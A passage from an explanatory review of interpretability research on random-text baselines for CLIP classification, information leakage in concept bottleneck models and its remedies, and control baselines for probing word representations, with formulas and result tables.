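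The gain also reflects both the meaning of the phrases and the way they were chosen. Wang and Paschke selected the meaningful phrases by a regression on labelled images, but drew the random ones without this selection. Another of their experiments included trees with phrases drawn at random from the language model's list, which allows a rough separation of the two effects. On CIFAR-10, these trees reached 81.3 per cent, about 5 points more than with random dictionary words, and selecting the phrases added another 11 points. On the birds, meaningful text added about 10 points and selection about 8. These figures are approximate because the experiments were not run together, but meaning and selection clearly both matter.

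A phrase can be selected for its usefulness without describing the picture. For a correctly classified image of bowling, one of the most active concepts was "colored cue ball markings", which belongs to billiards. For the clean and jerk, a weightlifting movement, the tree used "child-sized cleaning tool", which Wang and Paschke suspect came from the word "clean".

### Random text without a fitted readout

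All the models so far have a fitted readout, which can compensate for arbitrary directions. *Waffling around for Performance* (Roth, Kim and colleagues, 2023) reports that random text can help even when nothing is fitted. CLIP can classify an image without further training by comparing it with a sentence for each class, such as "A photo of a waffle", and choosing the class whose sentence has the highest cosine similarity to the image. An earlier method improved on this by adding descriptions from GPT-3, such as "which has a round shape", and averaging the similarities over each class's descriptions.

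Roth and colleagues kept the class name and replaced the descriptions with random words ("foot loud") or random characters ("jmhj"), usually 30 per class. They call this WaffleCLIP. The table gives average accuracy over eight datasets and accuracy on the birds, both in percent.

| Text added to the class name | Eight datasets | CUB birds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.3 | 51.3 |
| GPT-3 descriptions of the class | 58.6 | 52.5 |
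| Random words and characters | 58.6 | 52.4 |
| One random sample of GPT-3 descriptions, the same for every class | 58.2 | 52.6 |
| GPT-3 descriptions with the words shuffled | 57.6 | 52.2 |
| GPT-3 descriptions of a different class | 55.0 | 52.5 |

The random text gave the same improvement as the GPT-3 descriptions. The argument about independent directions cannot explain this, because there are no weights to adjust and every sentence contains the correct class name. Roth and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to averaging.

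To see how averaging could help, let $v$ be the vector of the image and $t_{c,m}$ the text vector of class $c$ with the $m$-th ending, all of length one. Then

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} v^{\top}t_{c,m} = v^{\top}\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} t_{c,m}\right),$$

so averaging the cosines amounts to giving each class a new, averaged text vector. As a simple model, suppose that $t_{c,m} = a_c + r_m + e_{c,m}$, where $a_c$ depends only on the class, $r_m$ only on the ending, and $e_{c,m}$ is a quirk of that particular combination. If all classes share the same endings, the $r_m$ terms add the same amount to every class and cannot change which one wins. The quirks partly cancel. If they are independent and average to zero, 30 endings reduce their typical size to $1/\sqrt{30}$, or 18 per cent. What remains is mostly $a_c$, a cleaner vector for the class name. A single sentence keeps its quirk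 in full.

Two experiments by Roth and colleagues fit this account. When they scored each class by the highest cosine among its GPT-3 descriptions instead of the average, accuracy over eleven datasets fell from 56.1 to 54.7 per cent, slightly below the 55.0 per cent for the class name alone. If CLIP had been matching a description to a visible detail, the best match should have worked well. They also added random noise directly to the text vectors, which did not help at any strength. Noise centred on a vector averages out to that same vector, including its quirk, whereas changing the text changes the average.

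The last row of the table shows that the meaning of the descriptions affects CLIP's accuracy. Descriptions of the wrong class lowered the average to 55.0 per cent, more than two points below adding nothing. But the effect varied greatly between datasets. On satellite images, accuracy fell from 43.3 to 33.6 per cent. On bird images, descriptions of another species worked as well as the right ones, even though a list of the right plumage details would have looked like a good explanation.

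Descriptions and random text also differ somewhat in their effects. The GPT-3 descriptions changed the predicted class for more images than random text did, even on datasets where random text was more accurate. Roth and colleagues obtained 59.5 per cent accuracy by combining random text with a general category, as in "A photo of a food: a waffle", and 60.2 per cent when they added the GPT-3 descriptions.

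### Descriptions without the class name

When every description includes the class name, a gain from averaging can't be distinguished from a gain from the descriptions' meaning. Ma, Rietdorf and colleagues (2024), in *Does VLM Classification Benefit from LLM Description Semantics?*, separated the two by using the name in only one sentence per class. The class "apple pie" keeps "An image of apple pie", but its descriptions are phrases like "crispy brown crust" without the name. Random characters without the name carry no information about the class, so they can no longer help by refining its vector.

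They also replaced the language model's choice of descriptions with their own selection method. For each image, the method uses the class names to shortlist a few candidate classes. It then selects descriptions that give one candidate's labelled training images a higher average score than its rivals' images. For example, "sailing through the air" can separate an albatross from a penguin. A language model might reasonably write "is a seabird" for either bird, but that description cannot separate them.

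On the birds, accuracy was 53.8 per cent with five selected descriptions per candidate, 51.8 per cent with the descriptions GPT-3 had assigned to each species, and 51.7 per cent with the name alone. The gaps were much larger when Ma and colleagues gave the sentence with the name a weight of zero. Accuracy was then 41.5 per cent with selected descriptions, 3.5 per cent with a language model's assignments, and 0.4 per cent with random assignments, which is about what guessing among 200 species would give.

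These last three figures are less comparable than they look, because the selection method still uses the names to shortlist three species. The name alone is right for 51.7 per cent of the photographs, so the correct species is on the shortlist at least that often. Picking one of the three at random would be right for between 17 and 33 per cent of the photographs, far more than 0.4 per cent. But 41.5 per cent is above this range, so the selected descriptions do carry information that distinguishes similar species.

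In the usual setting, where every description includes the class name, selected descriptions also beat random text on the birds, by 56.3 to 52.4 per cent with 20 descriptions per class. On ImageNet, both scored 63.3 per cent. Ma and colleagues suspect that the varied backgrounds in its photographs make it harder to find descriptions that hold for a whole class.

Their reply refutes the idea that descriptions help only through averaging. It is weaker evidence that their meaning helps, since the selection uses labelled images and could find a useful direction in almost any text. Ma and colleagues also ran the selection on a pool of descriptions labelled "Random". On the birds, this gave 52.3 per cent, 1.5 points below the 53.8 from GPT-3's pool. On a dataset of 102 kinds of flower, the random pool gave 66.1 per cent and GPT-3's pool 66.4, while GPT-3's own assignments had reached 63.0. Nearly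 all of the improvement on the flowers therefore came from using labels to choose the text, rather than from having a language model write it.

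## Accurate concept names on scores that carry other information

"Foot loud" is an obviously poor reason for calling a bird an albatross, but a score with a sensible name can also mislead. It can match annotators' judgments of when the concept is present and still influence the prediction through information about the answer that the named concept doesn't contain. Researchers call this *leakage*.

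*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* illustrates leakage with CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The task is to predict whether a photograph has the label "male" from 39 other attributes, including "young". Suppose some photographs show a basketball team's name, and most of these are of men. Training can then raise the "young" score slightly wherever the name appears. The score remains accurate about age, but it now also helps to predict gender.

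### A difference in the second digit

As an extreme case, suppose every photograph shows a young person and half are labeled "male". The "young" score is 0.58 for every man and 0.51 for every woman. Scores above 0.5 count as "present", so the concept is always correct. The readout computes $100c - 54.5$, where $c$ is the "young" score, and predicts "male" if the result is positive. The result is +3.5 for men and −3.5 for women, so these predictions are also always correct. The only reason given for each prediction would be "young", even though everyone in the data is young.

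If we round the scores, both become 1 and the total is 45.5 for everyone, so the model now predicts "male" for all the women. If a user corrects a woman's score from 0.51 to its true value of 1, the model also wrongly predicts "male" for her.

### Looking for 3s and 4s where there are none

The first demonstrations of leakage date from 2021. Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*, credit Margeloiu and colleagues with showing it in models that learn concepts and classes together. Mahinpei and colleagues then found it in models that learn the concepts first.

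Mahinpei and colleagues trained a model to decide whether a handwritten digit is odd or even, using only two concepts, "is a 3" and "is a 4". They removed every 3 and 4 from the training and test images, so both concepts were false for all the remaining images and knowing them could not help. The model still reached about 69 per cent accuracy, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing. When Lockhart and colleagues ran a version of this test, accuracy was 67.3 per cent with the original scores and 50.5 per cent with scores rounded to 0 or 1.

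They explain the effect with artificial data in the plane. Four clusters of points are centred at $(-1,-2)$, $(1,-1)$, $(1,1)$ and $(-1,2)$. The clusters belong to classes 0, 1, 0 and 1, in that order, and the concept is present in the two upper clusters. Each class has one cluster with the concept and one without, so the concept label does not help predict the class.

A model can learn this concept from a point's height alone. If the score is the sigmoid of the height, the four centres have scores of 0.12, 0.27, 0.73 and 0.88. The clusters remain distinct, and a nearest-neighbour classifier using only the learned score classified 85.6 per cent of the points correctly, compared with 49.5 per cent when the score was rounded. A linear readout would get at most three of the four centres right, because the classes alternate along the score.

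Random directions are useful for the same reason: a projection keeps everything that varies along its direction.

### Measuring the extra information

Most measures of leakage compare the learned scores with the annotators' labels. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* starts with the concepts that should be least useful. It ranks the $k$ concepts by the correlation of their true labels with the class, lowest first. For each $\ell$, it trains one linear classifier on the first $\ell$ true labels and another on the first $\ell$ learned scores. If $g_\ell$ is the second classifier's advantage in $F_1$, a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1, then

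$$\mathrm{LEAK} = \frac{1}{kZ}\sum_{\ell=1}^{k}\max(g_\ell, 0),$$

where $Z$ scales the result so that its maximum is 1.

On CelebA, a model trained on human annotations had a LEAK of 0.41. VLG-CBM, which gets its concept labels from an object detector, had 0.92. On the bird photographs, the scores were only 0.10 and 0.02, respectively.

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, use mutual information instead. The entropy $H(y)$ is the uncertainty about the class, and the mutual information $I(a, y)$ is the amount by which knowing $a$ reduces it. For a concept with true label $c_i$ and learned score $\hat{c}_i$, the *concepts-task leakage* is

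$$\mathrm{CTL}_i = \max\left(0,\; \frac{I(\hat{c}_i, y) - I(c_i, y)}{H(y)}\right).$$

In the example with 0.51 and 0.58, the true label is the same for everyone, so $I(c_i, y) = 0$. The score identifies the class completely, so the leakage is 1, the highest possible value. *Interconcept leakage* measures how much more the learned scores reveal about each other than the true labels do. Let $R(a, b) = I(a, b)/\sqrt{H(a)H(b)}$, which puts the mutual information on a scale from 0 to 1. Then

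$$\mathrm{ICL}_{ij} = \max\bigl(0,\; R(\hat{c}_i, \hat{c}_j) - R(c_i, c_j)\bigr).$$

These measures can distinguish between models that are equally accurate. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on synthetic images of coloured shapes, and both predicted every concept and every class correctly. When all the scores were replaced with the true concept values, one model still predicted every class correctly, but the other fell 67 percentage points short of a readout trained on the true values. Both leakage measures were higher for the second model. Across eight settings, the correlation between concepts-task leakage and this kind of failure ranged from 0.49 to 0.84.

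Concept errors had a tenth as much weight in the second model's training. Parisini and colleagues identify several other causes, including an incomplete list of concepts. For example, a model that recommends cancer treatment may have concepts only for a local biopsy, although the right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread. Training then rewards scores that carry the missing information. When the team removed concepts, leakage rose in 14 of 15 comparisons.

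A readout that is too simple has a similar effect. If a class requires exactly one of two concepts, no linear readout can compute it from the true values, so training may build the rule into the scores. Leakage rose in seven of nine comparisons when the true rule was nonlinear and the readout linear. Giving concept errors more weight reduced leakage but did not eliminate it.

Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, ask what all the scores together add once all the true concepts are known:

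$$I(y; \hat{c} \mid c) = H(y \mid c) - H(y \mid \hat{c}, c).$$

They estimate the two terms by training one classifier on the true concepts and another on the true concepts plus the scores. On synthetic data with a known amount of leakage, the estimates mostly rose and fell with the leakage, although a few were negative, which is impossible for the true quantity.

A score can count as leaky under one definition but not another. Suppose the score for "yellow belly" also reflects beak length. It may then predict the species better than the true belly label does, which counts as concepts-task leakage. Makonnen and colleagues would not count this as leakage if beak length is one of the concepts, because the true labels already supply that information.

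On the bird data, this second approach can miss extra information in the scores. After the majority vote within each species, the 112 attribute labels identify the species completely, and a readout that Parisini and colleagues trained on them reached 100 per cent accuracy. $H(y \mid c)$ is therefore zero, and so is the conditional measure, whatever the scores contain. LEAK has the same problem once it includes enough attributes, because no score can beat a perfect classifier. VLG-CBM's 0.02 on the birds is therefore weak evidence that its scores carry no extra information.

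Faulty labels also distort the results. If annotators often overlook yellow bellies, a detector that finds them all will predict the species better than the labels do, and the measures will count its accuracy as leakage. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) reviewed 123 papers on concept bottleneck models. The bird dataset was the most popular, appearing in 72 papers, and the review lists noisy, missing and subjective annotations among its faults. The review proposes synthetic benchmarks, such as pictures of robots whose type follows a known rule, so that the true concepts are known.

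### Training on shuffled concept labels

Another test shuffles the annotators' attribute lists across the training photographs, so that one warbler gets a duck's list and another gets a gull's, then retrains the model with the species labels unchanged. The concept labels now have nothing to do with the pictures, so a model that predicts species only through the concepts should fall to chance, which is 0.5 per cent for 200 equally common species.

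A model trained on concepts and species together can avoid this fall. Suppose an attribute appears on 30 per cent of the shuffled lists. The best score for it is then 0.3 on every photograph. If the model moves the score by a small amount $\delta$ for some species, the usual concept loss (cross-entropy) rises by only about

$$\frac{\delta^2}{2 \cdot 0.3 \cdot 0.7}.$$

Shifting a concept score from 0.30 to 0.31 increases the concept loss by 0.00024, but with a readout weight of 1,000 it adds 10 points to a species' total. Training will allow that increase in loss unless concept errors are weighted heavily. This helps explain why leakage persists when the labels are correct.

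Rounding would turn both 0.30 and 0.31 into 0. But a model with rounded scores can still stay above chance if its network memorises the shuffled labels. Its scores on new photographs are then arbitrary functions of the image, much like random features, and a fitted readout may predict the species from them. The test therefore shows only that the accuracy did not depend on what the concepts mean, not how the information got into the scores.

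The permutation has to shuffle the lists across individual photographs. If it swapped lists between whole species, all photographs of a species would still have the same list, and the lists would identify the species just as well as before.

### Labels that give away the class

The way concept labels are collected can also make them identify the species. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, found this problem in VLG-CBM, where a language model lists attributes for each species and an object detector searches for each attribute only in photographs of the species it was listed for. All other photographs count as negative examples. If "black mask across eyes" is listed only for one species of shrike, every positive example is a photograph of that shrike, and learning the concept is nearly the same as learning the species.

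To test this, De Santis and colleagues replaced every attribute with "bird" followed by a random word, such as "bird pizza". The prefix made the detector more likely to find something. They left the rest of the procedure unchanged, so each random phrase was still associated with particular species.

They also limited how many concepts a prediction could rely on. Their measure, the *number of contributing concepts* (NCC), counts contributions to each prediction, whereas NEC counts non-zero weights. Let $u_{(1)} \ge u_{(2)} \ge \dots$ be the absolute values of score times weight for one photograph and one class, in descending order. The count for that pair is the smallest $\kappa$ for which

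$$\sum_{s=1}^{\kappa} u_{(s)} \ge 0.95 \sum_{s=1}^{K} u_{(s)},$$

and NCC is the average over photographs and classes. In one explanation of a great grey shrike, "black mask across eyes" contributes 4.64, and the next four concepts contribute 1.75, 1.6, 0.3 and 0.23. The rest add almost nothing, so four concepts are enough to cover 95 per cent.

With random phrases, VLG-CBM came close to the original network's 76.67 per cent accuracy at an NCC of only about 1.5. Limiting the number of concepts cannot prevent this kind of leakage, because the readout can identify a species from a single score that detects it. A user who checked every reason behind a prediction might find only a random phrase such as "bird pizza".

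VLG-CBM has a large lead over random directions at five concepts per class, but it was trained on labels that revealed the species and the random directions were not. The comparison therefore cannot separate the value of the names from the value of those labels. A fair random baseline has to replace the names before annotation and then repeat every later step.

De Santis and colleagues then had the detector search for every attribute in every photograph. Accuracy fell substantially for both real and random phrases, though it was slightly higher for real ones at low NCC. With real attributes and an NCC of 5, accuracy was 69.12 per cent.

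The paper's own method, M-CBM, recovers some of the loss. Its concepts come from a sparse autoencoder trained on the bird network. GPT-4.1 names them, then labels up to about 1,000 photographs per concept, spread across the species. M-CBM reached 73.70 per cent at an NCC of 5. At an NCC of 10 or more, however, random words did about as well as the real names, and they stayed far above chance even under stricter limits.

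Part of the lead that real names have over random words at low NCC may come from example images rather than the names' meaning. When GPT-4.1 labelled photographs for a real concept, it also received 25 images that strongly activated the corresponding latent, but it received no examples for the random words. In a separate test, such examples raised GPT-4.1's agreement with the human bird annotations from 65.9 to 69.5 per cent.

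### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy is to round every score to 0 or 1. In *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, this lowered accuracy slightly, from 67.54 to 67.26 per cent on the bird dataset and from 39.33 to 38.02 per cent on CIFAR-100. The paper's own model also uses binary concepts but learns which ones tend to occur together. It reached 72.35 per cent on the bird dataset, and the paper reports no leakage in it.

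Researchers disagree about whether rounding concept scores to 0 or 1 removes all leakage. Parisini and colleagues say it does by definition, but they also train the readout separately, on the true labels. Makonnen and colleagues cite Mahinpei and colleagues for the finding that binary scores still leak, though less. One possible explanation is that a readout fitted to predicted concepts can use information in their errors. If a detector for yellow bellies also responds to sunlit leaves, its false alarms carry information about the habitat, and therefore about the species, even after rounding.

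Rounding also discards legitimate uncertainty. Lockhart and colleagues built a dataset in which a point belongs to one class exactly when its concept is impossible to determine. Accuracy was 99.7 per cent with the original scores but only 51.9 per cent with rounded ones. To address this, they run the network repeatedly while randomly switching off some of its units, round the scores each time, and average the results. This restored accuracy to 95.2 per cent, while accuracy stayed at chance on the digits without 3s and 4s. On a dataset with slighter ambiguity, the method reached only 59.5 per cent, compared with 99.5 per cent for the original scores.

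Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, limit the information in each score during training. Ordinary training requires the concept to be recoverable from its score $z_j$ but does not require anything else to be absent. They add the penalty

$$\frac{\gamma}{2}\sum_j \left(z_j - t_j\right)^2,$$

where the target $t_j$ is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. They also add random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every score. In the earlier example, the penalty would pull the scores of all the young people towards 3, and the noise would drown out small remaining differences between men and women.

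How much accuracy a model loses when leakage is limited depends on how much of its accuracy came from leakage. Almudévar and colleagues tested this on MPI3D, a set of images with known factors of variation, using concepts that revealed little about the shape the model had to identify. An ordinary bottleneck model still identified the shape 99.9 per cent of the time. Under the strictest limit, accuracy fell to 24.9 per cent, about what models with binary concepts achieved. On the birds, where the concepts are informative, the strictest limit lowered accuracy by about four points.

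| Remedy | Images | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary scores | CUB birds | 67.5 | 67.3 | *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* |
| Binary scores | CIFAR-100 | 39.3 | 38.0 | *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* |
| Strictest information limit | CUB birds | 77.6 | 73.5 | Almudévar and colleagues |
| Strictest information limit | CIFAR-10 | 73.8 | 70.5 | Almudévar and colleagues |
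| Strictest information limit | MPI3D | 99.9 | 24.9 | Almudévar and colleagues |
| Annotation without class labels, NCC of 5 | CUB birds | close to 76.7 | 69.1 | De Santis and colleagues |

The limit does not always work. Almudévar and colleagues withheld some attributes from training and measured how much the scores revealed about them beyond what the true concepts did. On MPI3D, the ordinary scores removed 28.1 per cent of the uncertainty about the withheld attribute, and the strictest limit reduced this to zero. On CIFAR-10, the strictest limit reduced it only from 18.5 to 17.6 per cent, and the model lost three points of accuracy.

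A low figure on this measure can also mislead. On another set of synthetic images, the measure was only 2.5 per cent under the mildest limit, yet the model still identified every shape correctly. Under the strictest limit, it identified about 30 per cent of them. The measure tracks the withheld attributes, here wall and floor colour, so it can miss information about shape.

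## Predicting named properties, and random ones, from word representations

A concept bottleneck model predicts an answer from named concepts. Language researchers often do the reverse and predict named properties from a representation. If the prediction succeeds, they conclude that the representation contains those properties. For example, if a regression can predict from the vector for "raven" that ravens have beaks, they usually conclude that the language model that produced the vector has learned this fact.

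The properties come from *feature norms*, tables that psychologists compile by asking people about words. Chronis, Mahowald and Erk (2023), in *A Method for Studying Semantic Construal in Grammatical Constructions*, used three of them. The McRae norms contain 2,526 properties that people listed for 541 concrete nouns, such as "has bristles" for a brush. The Buchanan norms list properties of more than 4,000 words, including abstract ones. The Binder norms contain ratings of 535 words on 65 dimensions, such as vision and taste. Chronis and colleagues fitted regressions to predict these norms from the vectors of BERT, a 2018 language model, and used the predicted properties to study grammar. They found, for instance, that a noun appears more agentive as a subject than as an object. An earlier paper, *Deriving Contextualised Semantic Features from BERT (and Other Transformer Model) Embeddings*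 (2020), called the Binder ratings "a powerful way to probe" what such models represent.

### A baseline that could not have scored higher

Herasimchyk, Abdelhalim and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction is not Explanation*, repeated the procedure with stricter controls. They took each word's 768-dimensional input vector from BERT, before the model has processed any context. Their main method, partial least squares regression, compresses this vector into a smaller set of numbers that vary together with the properties, then predicts every property linearly from those numbers. They used 25 numbers for the McRae norms, 80 for Buchanan and 20 for Binder. A small neural network with the same number of hidden units gave almost the same results. They tested the regression only on words that were not used to fit it.

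For the McRae and Buchanan norms, the score depends on the ten properties with the highest predicted values. If $h$ of them are among the $n$ properties listed for the word, the score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2h}{10 + n}.$$

The average McRae noun has 13.4 properties, so a score of 0.25 means about three of the ten guesses are right. For the Binder norms, the score is the rank correlation between predicted and real ratings.

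The regression scored 0.25 on McRae, 0.18 on Buchanan and 0.74 on Binder. The usual baseline, which replaces the whole table with random numbers, scored about 0.01 on all three. By this comparison, BERT's vectors contain a lot of information about the properties.

But filling the table with random numbers also removes its zeros. If every non-zero entry counts as a property, each noun has 2,526 properties, and even ten correct guesses score only $20/2{,}536$, or 0.008. Herasimchyk and colleagues also predicted the random McRae table from itself, and the score was again 0.01. So the baseline on the two sparse norms would have been this low for any representation.

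### Baselines that keep the structure

The stricter baselines preserve more of the original table. One gives each word the same number of properties as before but picks them at random. Another replaces every value with the difference in length between the word and the property's name, which is meaningless. Herasimchyk and colleagues also predicted tables from themselves to estimate the best score the method can reach.

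| What the regression predicts | McRae ($F_1$) | Buchanan ($F_1$) | Binder (correlation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real properties, from BERT | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.74 |
| Random numbers, from BERT | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Shuffled properties, from BERT | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.30 |
| Differences in name length, from BERT | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.71 |
| Real properties, from themselves | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.90 |
| Shuffled properties, from themselves | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.59 |

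The real McRae properties score 25 times as high as random numbers, but only 2.5 times as high as shuffled properties. On Binder, the real ratings score 0.74, barely above the 0.71 for differences in name length.

Sparsity, the explanation Herasimchyk and colleagues give, can't fully explain how the regression predicts shuffled properties of unfamiliar words. Ten blind guesses from 2,526 properties would produce only 0.05 matches per noun on average, while a score of 0.10 takes about 1.2. Property frequency is a more likely explanation. If the shuffle leaves common properties common, the regression can predict the same ten for every noun without using the word vector.

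Name lengths are predictable for a similar reason. The differences in length from "taste", "bright" and "audition" are 2, 3 and 5 for "sun", 1, 2 and 4 for "song", and 0, 1 and 3 for "raven". The ranking is the same each time, so a regression that always predicts this ranking gets a perfect correlation on these words. Herasimchyk and colleagues suspect that the many ties in the ranking also inflate the score. Real ratings may have the same weakness, since people probably rate most words higher on some dimensions than on others. Predicting each dimension's average rating for every word would show how much of the 0.74 depends on BERT.

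The upper bounds are low because 25 numbers cannot encode 2,526 properties and because 67 per cent of the McRae properties each belong to only one noun. When that noun is in the test set, the regression has no training examples of the property. These cases make up about 23 per cent of all noun-property pairs. A score of 0.25 is therefore close to the best this procedure can do, and comparing it with Buchanan's 0.18 is little help in judging which properties BERT represents better.

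In another test, Herasimchyk and colleagues replaced only the categories in the McRae norms, so that a raven might become a fruit and a building instead of a bird and an animal. The score fell from 0.25 to 0.23. They find this drop surprisingly small, but a raven has only three categories in the norms, and all its other properties stayed correct. Scoring the categories alone would be a better test.

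*LLMs Explain't* (Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, describes the shuffled properties as reaching "nearly the same scores" as the real ones. However, its table gives 0.10 for shuffled properties against 0.25 for real ones, 0.06 against 0.18, and 0.30 against 0.74. BERT's vectors do help to predict the real properties, but the stricter baselines show that the size of the score does not measure how much the vectors contain.

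### Copying from similar words

Even the part of the score that does come from the vectors need not reflect separate knowledge of each property. In a linear regression of this kind, the prediction of property $p$ for a new word $x$ is a weighted sum over the training words,

$$\hat{y}_p(x) = \sum_i a_i(x)\, y_{ip},$$

apart from a constant. Here $y_{ip}$ is the value of property $p$ for word $i$, and the same weights $a_i(x)$ apply to every property. The stock-market forecasts that Nagel analysed have this form too.

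If the weights for "raven" are 0.6 for "crow", 0.3 for "eagle" and 0.1 for "aeroplane", the prediction is 0.9 for "has a beak", "lays eggs" and any other property that crows and eagles share and aeroplanes lack. This only requires words for birds to have similar vectors, which they do because they occur in similar contexts. No part of the vector has to represent beaks. *An analysis of property inference methods* (2022) obtained its best results with label propagation, which explicitly passes properties between similar words.

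Herasimchyk and colleagues therefore also measured similarity directly. They took the ten nearest neighbours of each predicted list of properties and counted how many were also neighbours in the norms. With real properties, the shares were 37 per cent for McRae, 18 per cent for Buchanan and 56 per cent for Binder. With shuffled properties, they were 19, 2 and 19 per cent, about what guessing would give if the neighbours come from the same tenth of the words. Name lengths reached only 30 per cent on Binder. This measure separates real from meaningless properties much better and supports the paper's conclusion that the regression recovers which words are alike rather than what makes them alike.

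Classifiers do seem to predict some properties from word vectors better than similarity alone can. Sommerauer and Fokkens (2018), in *Firearms and Tigers are Dangerous, Kitchen Knives and Zebras are Not*, compared classifiers with a method that accepts the words nearest to the average positive example. They included near misses, such as a sled for "has wheels". For wheels, the nearest-word method had an $F_1$ of 0.90 and the best classifier 0.96, so similarity was nearly enough. For "is dangerous", the scores on their crowd-labelled words were 0.61 and 0.86. The classifiers correctly labelled cocaine as dangerous, although it is far from the average dangerous thing.

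The gap for "is dangerous" overstates the classifier's advantage. Of the 215 words, 131 had this property, so answering "yes" every time gives an $F_1$ of 0.76. The classifier scores about 0.10 higher than that, which is still some evidence that the vectors encode the property.

*Semantic projection* (2018) defines a direction from words such as "small" and "large", without fitting a readout to the ratings, then ranks the members of one category, such as animals, along it. Since all the items belong to the same category, knowing the category does not help predict how their ratings differ. Across 52 category-property pairs, the median correlation with human ratings was 0.47. That is lower than 0.74, but I would not expect a shared ranking or category membership to produce it.

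### A random label for every word

In an earlier check of this kind, *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) asked whether a probe that predicts parts of speech reads them from the representation or learns the task itself. Their *control task* randomly assigns each distinct word one of the 45 tags used in the real task and keeps that tag in every sentence. If "cat" gets the tag for a past-tense verb, it has that tag everywhere. These tags are unrelated to grammar, so the probe has to identify the word and remember its tag. *Selectivity* is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

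A linear probe on ELMo, a language model that preceded BERT, labelled 97.2 per cent of words correctly and scored 71.2 per cent on the control task, so its selectivity was 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer had almost the same accuracy, 97.3 per cent, but scored 92.8 per cent on the control task, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 points and lowered accuracy by 0.1 points.

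Selectivity also changed the comparison between layers. The untrained network in the table has random weights but receives ELMo's learned word vectors as input.

| Representation | Linear probe's accuracy (%) | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 31.4 |

Probes on the second layer are less accurate than those on the first and barely more accurate than those on random weights, but they have the highest selectivity of the three. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the first layer rely more on recognising individual words.

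Control tasks and the shuffled norms test different things. Most words in Hewitt and Liang's test sentences also occur in the training sentences, so a probe can use remembered labels. Remembered labels don't help in the experiments on norms, because every test word is new. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) includes tasks on short word sequences in which no sequence appears in both the training and test data. The control probes for these tasks did worse than guessing the average, with a negative $R^2$, so subtracting their score made selectivity higher than the real probe's own score.

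### Objections to control tasks

The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still presents high selectivity as a sign that a representation genuinely encodes a property. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* disputes the method behind selectivity. No method can beat a lookup table on the control task, which removes the ambiguity that makes real tagging difficult, since "love" can no longer be both noun and verb. The paper also questions whether a good probe should be bad at memorising, since knowing a language involves memorising words.

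It recommends using the most accurate probe available and comparing the representation $R$ with a version $c(R)$ that keeps only the identity of the word. The gain in information about the tag $T$ is

$$H(T \mid c(R)) - H(T \mid R),$$

where $H$ is the remaining uncertainty. For English, standard word vectors without context left 0.39 bits of uncertainty about the part of speech, and BERT left 0.23, so context contributed 0.16 bits out of an initial 3.61. For Basque and Turkish the estimated gain was negative, which is impossible for the true quantity and means that the probes were imperfect.

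Control accuracy depends on the representation as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy dropped substantially when a random model replaced the trained one. Representations that make words easy to identify therefore get lower selectivity, even if they encode grammar as well as others do.

Selectivity can also be negative for a property that the representation contains. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, selectivity was negative throughout training for a word's depth in the grammatical tree. Depth depends mostly on the rest of the sentence, so a random label tied to the word is easier to predict. The control may have no purpose when there is no link between words and labels to memorise, as *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) argues for its probes of character counting.

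### Controls for the likely shortcut

Recent studies often use a control that rules out a specific shortcut the probe could take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predicts success from a language model's hidden states at different positions in its reasoning. Some positions have higher success rates than others, so a probe could score well using position alone. The control shuffles labels only among states at the same position, which keeps each position's success rate the same. The real probes still score higher than the control, by an average of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in another, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

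Such checks catch false positives. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), a probe for object colours had the right answer among its top ten guesses 82 per cent of the time, compared with 88 per cent for the control probe. *FactoryBench* (2026) combines shuffled labels with an untrained network, a probe on simple statistics of the raw input, and test episodes that don't overlap with the training data.

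Random projections keep much of the original information, so they can't replace shuffled labels as a measure of chance performance. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) compresses hidden states to 64 random features and correctly treats the result as a test of compression rather than a chance level.

Shuffles and control tasks replace the property being predicted, which makes their scores awkward to subtract from the real one. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, keeps the property and weakens the input instead. The *floor* is what simple features of the input already predict, and the *ceiling* is what the full input could predict. A probe's score then becomes

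$$U = \frac{\text{score} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}.$$

Garg applied this to published claims about language models, usually with the ceiling set to 1. One claim was that Llama-2 represents where places are. Short letter sequences in the names alone explained 61 per cent of the variance in the coordinates of places around the world, but the probes clearly did better. Within New York City, the letters explained 33 per cent and the probes 22 or 36, depending on the model's size, so the probe results are no evidence that the model has a map of the city. Probes for the age, gender, education and social status of a model's users were 94 to 98 per cent accurate, but a classifier given only the text of the conversations reached 92 to 98 per cent.

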